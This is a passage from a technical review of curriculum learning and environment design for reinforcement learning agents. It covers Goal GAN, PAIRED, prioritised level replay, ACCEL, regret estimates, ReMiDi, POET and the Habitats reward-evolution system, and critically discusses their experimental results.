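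Making small edits to solvable goals helps when many candidates are impossible. A small edit to a solvable maze usually leaves it solvable, though one misplaced wall can block the exit. Goal GAN had to learn from data which places the agent could reach, and it did fairly well in tests where these places were a small part of a high-dimensional space. But its networks have a fixed number of outputs, which suits a pair of coordinates better than goals that vary in length, such as obstacle courses or Song and Schneider's lists of 20 to 300 numbers.

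Each approach can also lose diversity in its own way. Mutated levels stay close to their parents. Crossover alone can only rearrange what the first population contained, and Song and Schneider attribute the poorer result without mutation to this limit. Generative adversarial networks are known for collapsing onto a few kinds of output. Goal GAN avoided this in the branching maze, where it proposed goals along several paths at once, but that maze had only two dimensions.

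Neither paper compares a generator network with an evolutionary search on the same tasks. The closest comparison is in Song and Schneider's study, which includes a baseline called SPDL that gradually shifts a probability distribution over scenarios described by a fixed number of values. Walkers trained with SPDL failed on 20.9% of courses, against 4.0% for the evolutionary method. On a one-legged hopping robot, the figures were 8.7% and 7.3%, a difference within experimental error. These results fit the idea that flexible descriptions help most when levels are long and varied, but the two methods differ in too many other ways to be sure.

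### Searching over the order of tasks

Evolution can also work on the sequence itself. Jiwatode, Schlecht and Dockhorn (2024), in *Online Optimization of Curriculum Learning Schedules using Evolutionary Optimization*, start with a fixed set of levels, grids of four sizes in which an agent has to find a key and a door or avoid moving obstacles. Each candidate is a short list of levels to train on in order. The search trains the agent on each list and scores it by

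score = Σ γʲ · rewardⱼ

where rewardⱼ is the agent's average performance on all the levels after the jth part of the list. After a few generations, the agent trains on only the first part of the best list, and the search begins again from there. Planners call this a *rolling horizon*, because the plan always looks the same distance ahead.

Success rates and learning progress are indirect signs that practice will help. This search tries the practice and measures the result on everything the agent is supposed to learn. Other methods give up this ideal because it requires too much training. With three lists of three parts each and three generations, the search needs 27 trial periods of training to choose the next period.

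The results hardly justify this. The search gave steadier results than choosing lists at random, and it did better than a simple rule that moved the agent to a larger grid when it scored above 85% and to a smaller one when it fell below 50%. On the grids with moving obstacles, though, rotating through all four sizes worked slightly better. The curves are close together, and each method had five runs. Looking two parts ahead was a little better than looking one ahead, but looking three or four ahead was much worse, which surprised Jiwatode and colleagues. An agent trained only on the largest grid learned almost nothing, so some curriculum was clearly necessary, but it didn't have to be evolved.

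### When no goal counts for more than another

Coverage gives every goal equal weight, but the designers still chose coverage as the target. Åström, Topp and Malec (2025), in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, removed more of the designers' influence. Their agent ignores the environment's reward. It repeatedly picks something it could observe, such as a position, and tries to bring it about. It chooses goals at random, favours places it has seldom visited, or favours goals whose success rate is close to a preset value. When it fails, it learns from the attempt by treating the places it did reach as if they had been the goal.

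The researchers then gave the trained agent the environment's usual task. On a small grid with a cliff, it found the best route slightly sooner than an agent trained on the real reward. On Frozen Lake, it took two to three times as long as the other agent to reach a similar level. Frozen Lake is a grid where the agent moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways.

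Selection by success rate did worse than the other two rules on Frozen Lake. Slipping limits how often the agent can reach some squares, even with the best possible policy. Where that limit was close to the preset success rate, the agent kept practising goals it had already mastered. For the same reason, this rule would keep giving the Minecraft agent the goal of collecting jungle planks.

The average success rate over all goals rose and became fairly steady, but success on any one goal swung widely during training. Åström and colleagues attribute this to training that gives no goal priority over the others. An update that improves ten goals and ruins one can still raise the average, even if the ruined goal is the one somebody will later ask for. The same swings occurred in a task without chance events, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, so slippery ice can't be the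 whole explanation. The researchers don't yet know whether the cause is forgetting or some other instability in training. The car reached the harder of two hilltops earlier than the agent trained on rewards, but it didn't keep the ability. Anyone who wants such an agent for one particular goal should therefore test it on that goal first, and may have to train it further with that goal as the final task.

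## What should an adversary that sets the tasks aim for?

Success rates and learning progress describe only the agent's own results, not how much better it could do. Another family of methods compares the agent's return with the best return achievable. In these methods, the task-setter is an *adversary*, a player in a game against the agent with an objective of its own. Suppose it can choose between three mazes:

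| Maze | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed: walls surround the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short: the agent has nearly mastered it | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Winding: solvable, but the agent usually fails | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

An adversary that minimises the agent's return picks the sealed maze, where the agent can learn nothing. A helper that maximises the return picks the short maze, where the agent has little left to learn. An adversary that maximises regret, the best possible return minus the agent's, picks the winding maze. Once the agent's return there exceeds 0.7, its regret falls below 0.1, and the adversary switches to the short maze.

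### Minimax regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, turned this idea into a training method. The designers supply an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of walls, and the adversary sets them. The agent should end up with the policy π that solves

```
min over π  of  max over θ  of  [ U(π*_θ, θ) − U(π, θ) ]
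```

where θ is a level, U is the expected return and π*_θ is the best policy for that level. The expression in brackets is the regret, so the agent looks for the policy whose worst regret on any level is as small as possible.

This rule, *minimax regret*, comes from Leonard Savage's work on decisions in which one can't assign probabilities to the possible situations. Training on random levels corresponds to an older rule from Laplace, which treats all possibilities as equally likely. Training against an adversary that minimises return corresponds to Abraham Wald's rule of making the worst outcome as good as possible. Wald's rule doesn't favour any policy in the three mazes, because every policy gets 0 in the sealed maze, and if returns can't be negative, 0 is the worst outcome for all of them.

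Dennis and colleagues proved that a minimax regret policy succeeds on every solvable level if three conditions hold. Every outcome must be either a success or a failure, and some policy must succeed on all solvable levels. The returns for successes must also differ from each other by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure, and so must the returns for failures. A policy that fails on a solvable level then has a regret at least as large as this gap, while a policy that succeeds on all solvable levels always has a smaller regret.

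If successes earn between 0.8 and 1 and failures earn 0, the condition holds, because successes differ by at most 0.2 and every success earns at least 0.8 more than a failure. If a slow success earns only 0.1, the condition doesn't hold, and the rule may select an agent that fails in a maze that takes a long time to solve but solves other mazes faster.

### A second agent as the yardstick

For most levels, nobody knows the best possible return. Dennis and colleagues estimate it by training another agent. Their method, PAIRED, has three learners. The *protagonist* is the agent that the designers want to train, the *antagonist* plays the same levels, and the adversary builds them. In the maze experiments, the adversary places the protagonist's starting point, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time. Both agents play the finished maze several times, and

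estimated regret = antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it. The adversary gets no reward for a sealed maze, because both agents score 0 in it.

Among mazes that only the antagonist can solve, the adversary does best with the easiest. If faster solutions earn more, the antagonist might get 0.9 in a short maze and 0.6 in a long one. If the protagonist fails in both, the short maze has the higher regret. Once the protagonist learns to solve it, the adversary has to build a longer one, so the difficulty rises with the protagonist's skill.

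Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents in mazes designed by people. PAIRED's agents solved one called Labyrinth in 40% of trials and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a return-minimising adversary solved 10% and 0%, and those trained on random mazes solved neither. On the simplest tests, such as a room with fewer or more blocks than usual, training on random mazes was good enough. In another experiment, an adversary applied forces to the joints of a one-legged hopping robot. When the return-minimising adversary could push at full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task feasible.

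PAIRED also guarantees that the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret, but only at a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. The adversary and antagonist must also be unable to gain by changing theirs together. Real training may never reach such a point.

The accuracy of the regret estimate also depends on how well the antagonist performs. If the antagonist never gets more than 0.2 in the winding maze, the estimated regret there is zero instead of 0.6. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the antagonist may get no learning signal, which makes the estimate inaccurate. It contrasts PAIRED with FARR, which trains a policy to solve each level it evaluates. FARR measures regret more directly, but solving each level more carefully leaves less computation for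 evaluating other levels.

### Replaying hard levels

PAIRED's adversary learns slowly because it has to place dozens of obstacles before it gets any feedback on its maze. *Prioritised level replay* uses a random level generator instead of a trained adversary. It scores each generated level by how much the agent could still learn there, and stores the highest-scoring levels in a buffer for the agent to replay.

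Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, connected this method to minimax regret. Suppose a share p of the training comes from replaying the levels with the highest regret and the rest from new random levels. They proved that, at equilibrium, the agent's worst-case regret is within

2 · (highest return − lowest return) · (1 − p)

of the smallest possible. If returns range from 0 to 1 and half the training uses random levels, this margin is 1. Regret can't be larger than that, so the guarantee is empty. The margin shrinks to 0.2 when p is 0.9 and disappears when p is 1.

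Jiang and colleagues therefore stopped training on the new random levels and used them only to find candidates for the buffer. The agent learned from less data but did better on unfamiliar mazes and car-racing tracks. On the racing task, PAIRED often built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, while replay selected the hardest of the random tracks.

Without an antagonist, the method has to estimate regret from the agent's own episodes. It uses the agent's *value function* V(s), a learned prediction of the return from state s onwards. Two estimates are common:

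- *Positive value loss* measures how much better each part of an episode went than V predicted, counts parts that went worse as zero, and takes the average.
- *MaxMC*, short for maximum Monte Carlo, subtracts the predicted return from the highest return the agent has ever had on the level.

If V predicts a return of 0.2 in the winding maze and the agent once got 0.8 there, MaxMC gives the correct regret of 0.6. If the agent's best return so far is 0.3, MaxMC estimates a regret of only 0.1. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that positive value loss is highly biased because it depends on what the current policy can do, but both estimates worked in their experiments.

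### Mutating the levels worth replaying

Replay can only choose among random levels. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* introduces ACCEL, which makes new levels by changing ones that are already in the buffer:

1. Partly fill the buffer with simple levels, such as empty rooms.
2. Decide at random whether to try a new level or replay an old one.
3. For a new level, test the agent on it without training, estimate the regret by positive value loss, and add the level to the buffer if the estimate is high enough.
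4. For a replay, pick a level from the buffer and train the agent on it.
5. Make a few random edits to the replayed level, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the goal.
6. Test the agent on the edited level without training, and keep this mutant if its estimated regret is high enough. Update the parent's score, then return to step 2.

ACCEL's outer loop scores levels by estimated regret. It assumes that similar levels have similar regret, so the neighbours of a useful level are often useful too. In one example, three mazes descended from the same parent look nearly identical from the starting square, but the agent needs a different route to reach the goal in each, so it can't solve all three by memorising one path.

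The researchers trained agents on small mazes and then tested them in much larger 51-by-51-tile mazes. ACCEL's agents succeeded in 53% of trials, compared with 25% for replay without mutation. Agents trained on random levels or with PAIRED failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a strategy that solves mazes of any size if all their walls connect.

On obstacle courses for a two-legged walker, with eight adjustable parameters, ACCEL's agents reached about 75% of the best possible performance. That was nearly three times the result for replay alone, and random levels did worse still. Many courses were too hard to be useful for training, and the researchers suspect that agents trained on them learned to avoid falling instead of walking forward. A smaller version with five parameters also included a method that selects courses by learning progress:

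| Test course | Replay without mutation | Learning progress | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 7% | 44% |
| Pits | 20% | 58% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 13% | 73% |
| Stairs (never seen in training) | 2% | 1% | 12% |
| Standard hard course | 21% | 20% | 65% |
| Extremely hard courses | 1% | 2% | 12% |

These are average solve rates over ten training runs. Selecting by learning progress worked about as well as ACCEL for pits and much worse for everything else.

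ACCEL's gains come from starting with simple levels as well as from mutation. When the researchers separated the two changes, adding mutation to ordinary replay helped, but starting simple mattered more for the walker. Starting simple may not always be possible, because in some games, such as hide-and-seek, a level that is easy for the agent might need a complicated layout.

ACCEL also produced courses about as hard as those from POET, the older system that evolves courses along with walkers, and it used far fewer simulated steps. The paper gives the figure as under 0.05% of POET's steps in one passage and under 0.5% in another. But POET trains a separate specialist for each course, while ACCEL trains one agent for all of them, so they aren't solving quite the same problem.

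### Mutating the task as well

ACCEL changes the maze, but the agent's task is always to reach the goal. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to instructions. In its system, ATLAS, each training problem pairs a level with a task. The levels are grids of rooms with coloured balls, squares, keys and doors.

A small state machine, or *reward machine*, encodes the task. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", it has three states:

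```
start         --(agent is in front of a ball)-->        ball reached
ball reached  --(agent is in front of a red square)-->  done
```

The agent gets a reward of 1 when the machine reaches "done" and nothing before that. Going to the red square first has no effect, because the machine's next step requires a ball. The agent's network receives the machine, its current state, and the agent's view of the 5 by 5 squares in front of it. Changing the machine changes the reward function, but the network's input always specifies which one applies. The final target of following any instruction in any level stays fixed, so the sequence of problems is still a curriculum.

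When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues sampled tasks and levels independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. A task could have up to five steps, and one missing object made the whole task impossible. For example, if each step had a 50% chance of being possible in a random level, a five-step task would be possible only about 3% of the time. Restricting tasks to objects in the level raised the solvable share to 83.4%. The remaining pairs may be unsolvable for subtler reasons, such as a key the agent can't reach.

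With independent sampling, agents trained on random pairs learned almost nothing. Replay and ACCEL did far better because estimated regret filtered out impossible pairs, raising the share of solvable pairs in their buffers to nearly 100%. Mutation sped up early learning and improved results on the problems where each method did worst, but by the end of training, replay scored about the same with and without it on 150 hand-designed problems. When most pairs were already solvable, random training caught up with both, at about 92%. The large advantage over random training therefore came mainly from avoiding impossible problems, which replay can do without evolution.

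Mutation can build complex problems from very simple ones. A version that began with one room, one object and one-step tasks performed about as well as the version that started from varied random problems. Removing either task edits or level edits made performance much worse.

The number of edits also mattered. Mutants normally differed from their parents by seven to ten edits. Performance fell by about 40% with one edit and about 15% with three, but changed little with 20. This is surprising if small changes are the safest way to find useful levels. Perhaps many single edits, such as moving an object not mentioned in the task, leave the problem essentially unchanged.

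### Do the estimates measure regret?

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether the usual estimates pick the levels they are supposed to. They took an agent trained with replay and MaxMC to drive a simulated robot through mazes. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from ones the agent never solved to ones it always solved, and calculated each estimate for every level.

MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with the success rate. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the true regret on a solvable level is about 1 minus the success rate, so a score that rises with the success rate ranks these levels in the wrong order. Positive value loss was weakly related to learnability, but it was so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered often scored highly. The researchers think both scores probably fail because the value function is inaccurate, since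 the robot sees too little of the maze to predict its return well.

Rutherford and colleagues then tested a score that measures regret almost exactly, 1 minus the success rate, using only levels they knew to be solvable. It did as well as their own method, which selects levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This suggests that maximising regret is a sound objective in these mazes and that the usual estimates of regret are at fault. But the score did poorly when impossible levels were included, because these always have a success rate of zero and so get the highest score. Selecting by learnability doesn't require removing impossible levels, because it gives them a score of zero. It also beat the usual estimates when four robots had to cross the same map.

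In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the regret estimate instead of replacing it. They explain why the older scores favour easy levels. Positive value loss is high when the agent does better than it predicted, but on a hard level it usually does worse. MaxMC is high only if the agent has already done well on the level at least once, which is unlikely on the hardest levels.

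Their alternative uses the most promising point in an episode. Suppose an agent expects a return of 0.2 at the start of a maze. Halfway through, it reaches a corridor from which it can expect 0.7, but then it takes a wrong turn and fails. If nothing in the maze is random, another policy could repeat the first half and get at least 0.7 on average, so the regret is at least 0.5, ignoring discounting. Their score, *maximised negative advantage*, averages these gaps over the episode. The score still relies on the value function, which could be too optimistic in an impossible maze, so the method sets it to zero for any level the agent has never solved.

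The new score improved both replay and ACCEL in ordinary mazes. The difference was clearer in mazes where the agent sometimes needed a key to open a door. Few random mazes required the key, since the agent could usually walk around the door. Replay with either of the older scores did extremely badly there, and selecting by learnability also did poorly. Mead and colleagues think learnability did poorly because it counts only whether the agent succeeded and ignores what happened along the way. The ranking of the methods depends on the environment, so results from plain mazes may not hold in other environments.

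Replay also performed worse as the researchers enlarged the key-and-door mazes from 13 by 13 squares to 17 by 17 and 21 by 21. They got better results with a trained generator that builds each part of the maze just before the agent sees it. This generator gets feedback throughout the episode, so it can learn which of its choices made the maze hard. Training took about four times as long as with replay or ACCEL, which is hard to justify for small mazes, where the results were similar.

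None of these scores fully distinguishes a sealed maze from a winding but solvable one that no agent has solved yet. PAIRED needs an antagonist that can solve the maze, MaxMC needs one good episode, and learnability and Mead's score are both zero until the agent succeeds at least once. So in practice these methods can only favour levels at the edge of what the agent or its antagonist can already do.

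### Regret that training can't remove

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found a problem that would remain even with perfect estimates of regret. In their example, the goal is at the end of the left or right branch of a T-shaped maze, and the agent can't see which. Finding the goal earns 1, and choosing the wrong branch earns −1. The best policy for a particular maze always turns toward the goal and earns 1. An agent that has to guess earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1, however long it trains.

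Now suppose the adversary can also choose ordinary mazes, where the agent earns 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Even an agent that always fails these mazes has a regret of at most 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve an ordinary one. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*. The agent has achieved the smallest possible worst-case regret, but minimax regret doesn't distinguish a policy that can solve ordinary mazes from one that can't.

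Learnability has the same weakness here as with the jungle planks in Minecraft. The agent finds the goal in half of its attempts at a T-maze, so the maze keeps the highest possible score. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suspect that any scoring function could have some limit of this kind.

The solution that Beukman and colleagues propose is to play the game in stages:

1. Train the agent and the adversary until the worst-case regret stops falling.
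2. Freeze the agent's behaviour in every situation it can encounter on the levels the adversary chose.
3. Start a new adversary that can choose only from the remaining levels, and train the agent's behaviour in all other situations.
4. Repeat until no levels remain.

In the example, the new adversary has to choose ordinary mazes. They look different from T-mazes, so the agent can learn to solve them without changing how it guesses. Beukman and colleagues proved that each stage preserves the original bound on regret and can't increase the worst-case regret on the remaining levels. Their practical version, ReMiDi, runs only a few stages. It uses a single network and skips training on the parts of episodes that look like earlier levels, so it preserves the old behaviour only approximately.

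In one experiment, an agent must pull the correct lever out of 64. The adversary can show or hide which lever is correct, and hiding it multiplies the reward or penalty by ten. Even the best guesser has a regret of about 19.7 when the answer is hidden, while regret can't be more than 2 when it is shown. An agent trained by replay practised almost entirely with the answer hidden, and it did little better than chance when the answer was shown. The agent trained with ReMiDi did equally well when the answer was hidden, and it always pulled the correct lever when the answer was shown.

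ReMiDi also did better than ordinary replay with four simulated robots, which the adversary could distract from walking with a task whose answer was impossible to guess. A four-legged robot scored 257 at walking after training with ReMiDi, compared with −50 after ordinary replay. Ordinary replay did less damage in a maze where the adversary could blindfold the agent. The agent trained almost entirely blindfolded but could still solve many of the test mazes.

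Beukman and colleagues designed these environments to cause stagnation and used exact regret to choose the levels. They acknowledge that stagnation hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy can often do well on every level. Another reason is that the usual estimates of regret are too inaccurate for the adversary to keep selecting the levels where regret is highest, so a better estimate could make stagnation more common. ReMiDi also needs information about which experiences are possible on which levels. This is easy to work out for levers and small mazes, but in a larger environment the method would probably have to learn it.

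## Can goals be evolved with no final task in view?

An adversary that builds mazes still trains the agent for a task the designers chose, such as reaching the exit. Some researchers leave out this final task, sometimes because they don't yet know which skills they will need, and sometimes because a score for the task can mislead the search. Suppose a search selects maze robots by how close they finish to the exit, and only a wall separates one dead end from the exit. Robots that enter the dead end score better than robots that start along the real route, which first leads away from the exit, so the search keeps the wrong ones. Lehman and Stanley (2011) call this *deception* and argue that measuring progress towards an objective can prevent a search from reaching it.

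### What can replace the task's score?

*Novelty search* stores earlier behaviours in an archive and selects the candidates that behave least like them, whether or not they make progress. In a maze, for example, it stops favouring robots that enter a dead end once a few have explored it. But Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016), in *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, explain that novelty search gets lost if robots can leave the maze, because there are endless new places to explore outside. The remedy was a *minimal criterion*, a condition that candidates must meet to reproduce, such as staying inside the maze. Exceeding it brings no further advantage.

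Soros and colleagues tested how the strictness of the criterion affects evolution in a simulated world where coloured creatures can reproduce only if they settle on ground that matches their own colours. They varied how close the match had to be across 50 runs, and in ten they let every creature reproduce. Evolution stagnated when the criterion was very strict and when there was none, but the creatures kept diversifying when it was in between.

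*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) applied the idea to two populations at once, mazes and the neural networks that navigate them. A network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze, and a maze could reproduce if at least one network solved it. With only these rules, every network could qualify by solving the same easy maze. The system therefore capped the number of networks that could qualify by solving any one maze, according to *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), a workshop report. It produced many kinds of maze in a single run without an archive of behaviours. But the system didn't reward a network for getting better at a maze it had already solved, and it discarded any maze that no current network could solve, even if a network could have learned to solve it with a little training.

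Selection can also keep the best candidate in each *niche*, where a niche is one thing a candidate can be good at. A candidate that is mediocre at most things survives if no other does as well in its niche.

### POET's terrains and walkers

POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, combines a minimal criterion with novelty and adds training. It maintains a population of pairs, each made up of an obstacle course and a two-legged walker that trains on it. The first course is flat. From then on, the system repeats these steps, though it creates and transfers only at intervals:

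1. It mutates courses whose walkers score at least 200, for example by making the gaps wider or the stumps taller.
2. It discards a new course if the walker it starts with scores below 50 or above 300, and gives priority to the courses least like earlier ones.
3. It trains every walker on its own course.
4. It tests the walkers on each other's courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

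POET keeps at most 20 courses active at once and retires the oldest to make room for new ones. Unlike the maze system, it can keep a course that no walker can finish yet, as long as one gets far enough to score 50. Step 3 evolves the network's weights directly, but a reinforcement-learning algorithm could train them instead.

POET solved courses that the same training method couldn't solve directly. Wang and colleagues picked three of its courses, with wide gaps, rough hills and high stumps, and trained new walkers on each from scratch. In five attempts per course, no walker scored above 40, while POET's walkers passed 230, the score that counted as solving a course. Falling costs 100 points, so the new walkers learned to stand still in front of the first difficult obstacle until time ran out.

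A conventional curriculum did better but still didn't match POET. It started on flat ground and gradually raised the obstacles towards one of POET's courses, with as much training as POET had used to get there. This often worked for courses in the easiest of three difficulty classes but failed for the other two.

Much of POET's advantage came from transfer, the copying of walkers from one course to another. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along in a crouch, and a copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps. The crouch made it stumble there, so it learned to stand up. The upright walker then replaced the crouching one on the flat course and eventually scored 349. With the same amount of training, the crouching walker reached only 309. A curriculum planned for flat ground would probably not have included stumps. In three further runs without transfer, POET solved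 no courses in the hardest class.

These comparisons favour POET because the researchers chose courses it had already solved, then tested whether other methods could solve them. POET might never produce a course that a designer picked in advance, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee reaching a chosen target.

The first version could also produce only a limited variety of courses, because it described them by a few numbers, such as stump height and gap width. It used the same numbers to judge novelty. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced both the description and the novelty measure. A small neural network now generates the ground by turning each horizontal position into a height, and it can evolve to produce almost any shape. To judge novelty, the system tests all current and past walkers on a course and ranks them. A course is novel if the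 ranking differs from those on other courses. For example, a walker that holds one leg in the air wastes energy on flat ground and comes last there, but it may come first among high stumps. This measure doesn't depend on specific features such as stumps, so it could work in other environments. On the original courses, it took about 82% more computation than the earlier hand-made measure to reach the same variety.

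The researchers measured progress by counting the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for every walker so far and that the system later solved. The original POET's count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations. The enhanced version was still finding new courses at 60,000, after about 12 days on 750 processor cores. Wang and colleagues expect it to stop eventually because a walker can physically cross only so much. Togelius, Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games*, mention PINSKY, which uses the same scheme for games played on a grid of tiles.

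### Scoring every policy under every reward

POET has no final course, but it rewards the same things throughout: moving forward, staying level, saving energy and not falling. Habitats, the Google DeepMind system, has no final reward either. Bolouri and colleagues run each generation as follows:

1. Train a new policy on each new reward. Earlier survivors keep their frozen policies.
2. Test every policy under every reward in the population, using the average return over ten episodes.
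3. Keep a reward only if its own policy does best under it and beats random actions.
4. Have a language model, the *planner*, decide how many new rewards to create. For each one, it picks up to three surviving parents, or none, and describes the change it wants.
5. Have a second language model, the *mutator*, turn each description into a reward program.

One of the test environments is a card table. The agent moves cards numbered 1 to 8 between a deck, its hand and three places on the table, and the environment has no rules for winning. Suppose the population contains three rewards for arranging the cards, and testing gives these made-up returns:

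| Policy trained for | Reward: ascending order | Reward: ascending in equal steps | Reward: three of a kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | **50** | 10 | 0 |
| Ascending in equal steps | 60 | **40** | 0 |
| Three of a kind | 0 | 0 | **4** |
| Nothing (random actions) | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The bold numbers are the policies' returns under their own rewards. In the first column, the policy trained for equal steps gets 60 and the policy trained for ascending order gets only 50, so the reward for ascending order is dropped. This can happen because cards in equal ascending steps are also in ascending order, and the equal-steps policy may have learned faster. In the middle column, 40 is the highest return, so this reward survives. In the last column, the trained policy beats the other two but does worse than random actions, so its reward is also dropped because the agent failed to learn it in the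 time available.

The planner also receives two summary numbers. The system first rescales each column so that the worst trained policy gets 0 and the best gets 1. *Specialist quality* is the average of the rescaled bold numbers, here (0.83 + 1 + 1) / 3, or 0.94. *Behavioural diversity* is the average cosine distance between the rows. This distance is 0 for two policies that do well under the same rewards in the same proportions, and 1 for two that do well under entirely different rewards. In the example the average is 0.71, because the first two policies are similar and the third is at distance 1 from both.

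The planner is instructed to try radical changes when quality is high and diversity is low, and simpler, smaller changes when quality is low and diversity is high. The mutator receives the parents' code, the planner's description and earlier rewards that it must not repeat. If its program doesn't run, it gets up to three more attempts.

The example also shows a weakness in the specialist quality measure. It was 0.94 even though only one of the three rewards survived and one policy was worse than chance. The measure compares a policy only with the rest of its population, so a group of policies that have all learned nothing can still score highly.

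### Does the planner help?

Bolouri and colleagues tested Habitats on the card table and on three simulated bodies: a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a cheetah. They compared it with two simpler versions that use the same survival rule. One has no planner, so the mutator just varies each survivor. The other writes new rewards without looking at any parents. These are averages over the four environments, with three runs in each:

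| Measure in the final generation | Habitats | No planner | No parents or planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural diversity | 0.3825 | 0.2180 | 0.1552 |
| Specialist quality | 0.8533 | 0.8222 | 0.7471 |

The difference in diversity is the stronger result. Habitats had the highest final diversity in every environment, and it stayed ahead when the search ran for more generations. But there were only three runs, and their results varied widely. On the card table, final diversity was 0.67 (standard deviation 0.20) for Habitats and 0.39 (standard deviation 0.27) without the planner. Bolouri and colleagues also point out that each method measures diversity using the rewards it created, so the numbers aren't on a common scale.

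Habitats' lead in specialist quality comes entirely from the cart and pole, where it scored 0.66 and the version without a planner scored 0.41. Over the other three environments, the version without a planner averaged 0.96 and Habitats 0.92. The planner-free version's perfect final score of 1 on the hopper is weak evidence of learning, because the number of distinct policies that beat random actions there by a clear margin was 0, rounded to the nearest whole number, compared with 3 for Habitats. New policies for the simulated bodies trained for only 100,000 steps in these experiments, which was probably too short for many of the rewards.

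The methods may also have used different amounts of computation. Every policy got the same training, but the planner chose how many new rewards to create, while the other versions created one per survivor.

### When one policy displaces several specialists

The card table also shows that a policy that becomes good at many things can reduce the population's diversity. In one run, the search created a reward that combined multiplication with equally spaced numbers. The policy trained on it did better than four specialists at their own rewards: cards in ascending order, cards in equal ascending steps, consecutive cards, and a pair in which one card divides the other. All four rewards disappeared, and the population shrank to a narrower set of behaviours.

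In POET, a visiting walker that does better on a course replaces the resident and the course stays, whereas in Habitats the reward is removed along with the losing policy. The population still contains a policy that can sort cards, but the search can no longer use the sorting reward as a parent. Bolouri and colleagues note that two nearly equal policies may swap ranks in a test of limited length, so chance can also remove a reward.

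The population recovered, and later generations added rewards for three different even cards, for descending cards in which each is divisible by the next, and for two matching cards on either side of a different one, with all the cards prime. A second run had a similar turnover later, and a third kept a broad mixture throughout. Bolouri and colleagues credit the planner with the recovery, which is plausible because it can detect that diversity has fallen and has instructions to respond. But they didn't restart the shrunken population without the planner, so we don't know whether the mutator would have restored the variety by itself.

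### What the survival rule leaves out

A reward can survive under this rule whether or not anyone wants the behaviour it teaches. With the cart and pole, the search produced a reward for letting the pole hang straight down while the cart moves along the track, which counts as failure in the usual task. In the card game, a reward for passing every turn would also survive if its policy passed more often than the other policies and more often than chance. On a physical robot, a reward for knocking objects off a table would survive if one policy learned to do it better than the others.

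The preference for worthwhile behaviour comes from the language models and their prompts, which ask for simple and interesting objectives and give examples. The cheetah prompt suggests running backward, and a backward gallop is the behaviour that Bolouri and colleagues present most prominently. The hopper prompt suggests hopping as high as possible, which another evolved reward encourages. So the selection rule didn't target these behaviours, but the prompts suggested some of them. Final diversity on the card table also varied with the choice of model, from 0.80 with Gemini 4 Argon to 0.49 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.38 with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

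Bolouri and colleagues tested whether the evolved behaviours are useful for anything else. Before evolution began, they chose ten card tasks and kept them out of the search. Afterwards, they drew 15 surviving policies at random from each run and froze them. A new agent then learned each task by choosing, at every step, which of the 15 policies should act. The researchers compared this agent with one that learned the task from scratch in 20,000 episodes. They counted a tie as half a win, so a win rate of 0.5 means the two were equally good.

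| Training episodes for the new agent | Habitats | No planner | No parents or planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 0.367 |
| 10,000 | 0.617 | 0.533 | 0.467 |
| 20,000 | 0.617 | 0.567 | 0.467 |

After 10,000 episodes, the agent using Habitats policies was slightly better than one that had trained from scratch for twice as long. This is evidence that selection without a task can produce reusable skills, but the gap between 0.617 and 0.533 is small, less than one task in ten. On five of the tasks, both agents averaged a return of exactly 10, so most of the difference comes from the other five. The scores for training from scratch are identical across all three seeds on every task, even where the agent got 8.36 or 6.72, so they may all come from a single run.

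The ten unseen tasks were fairly similar to what the search had produced. One rewards two matching cards around a different one, an arrangement that an evolved reward also required. Others reward three matching cards or cards in order. Tasks unlike anything a language model tends to suggest for a card table would better test how far the skills extend.

The comparison also leaves out the episodes used to evolve the policies. Training 15 policies for 20,000 episodes each takes 300,000 episodes. If reusing them saves 10,000 episodes per task, the savings match that total only after 30 tasks, without counting all the policies the search trained and discarded. Bolouri and colleagues still recommend training directly on the task when the designer knows it. They see their method as useful when the desired skills are unknown or numerous. Because the environments were small and the runs short, they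 don't claim that evolution would continue without limit.

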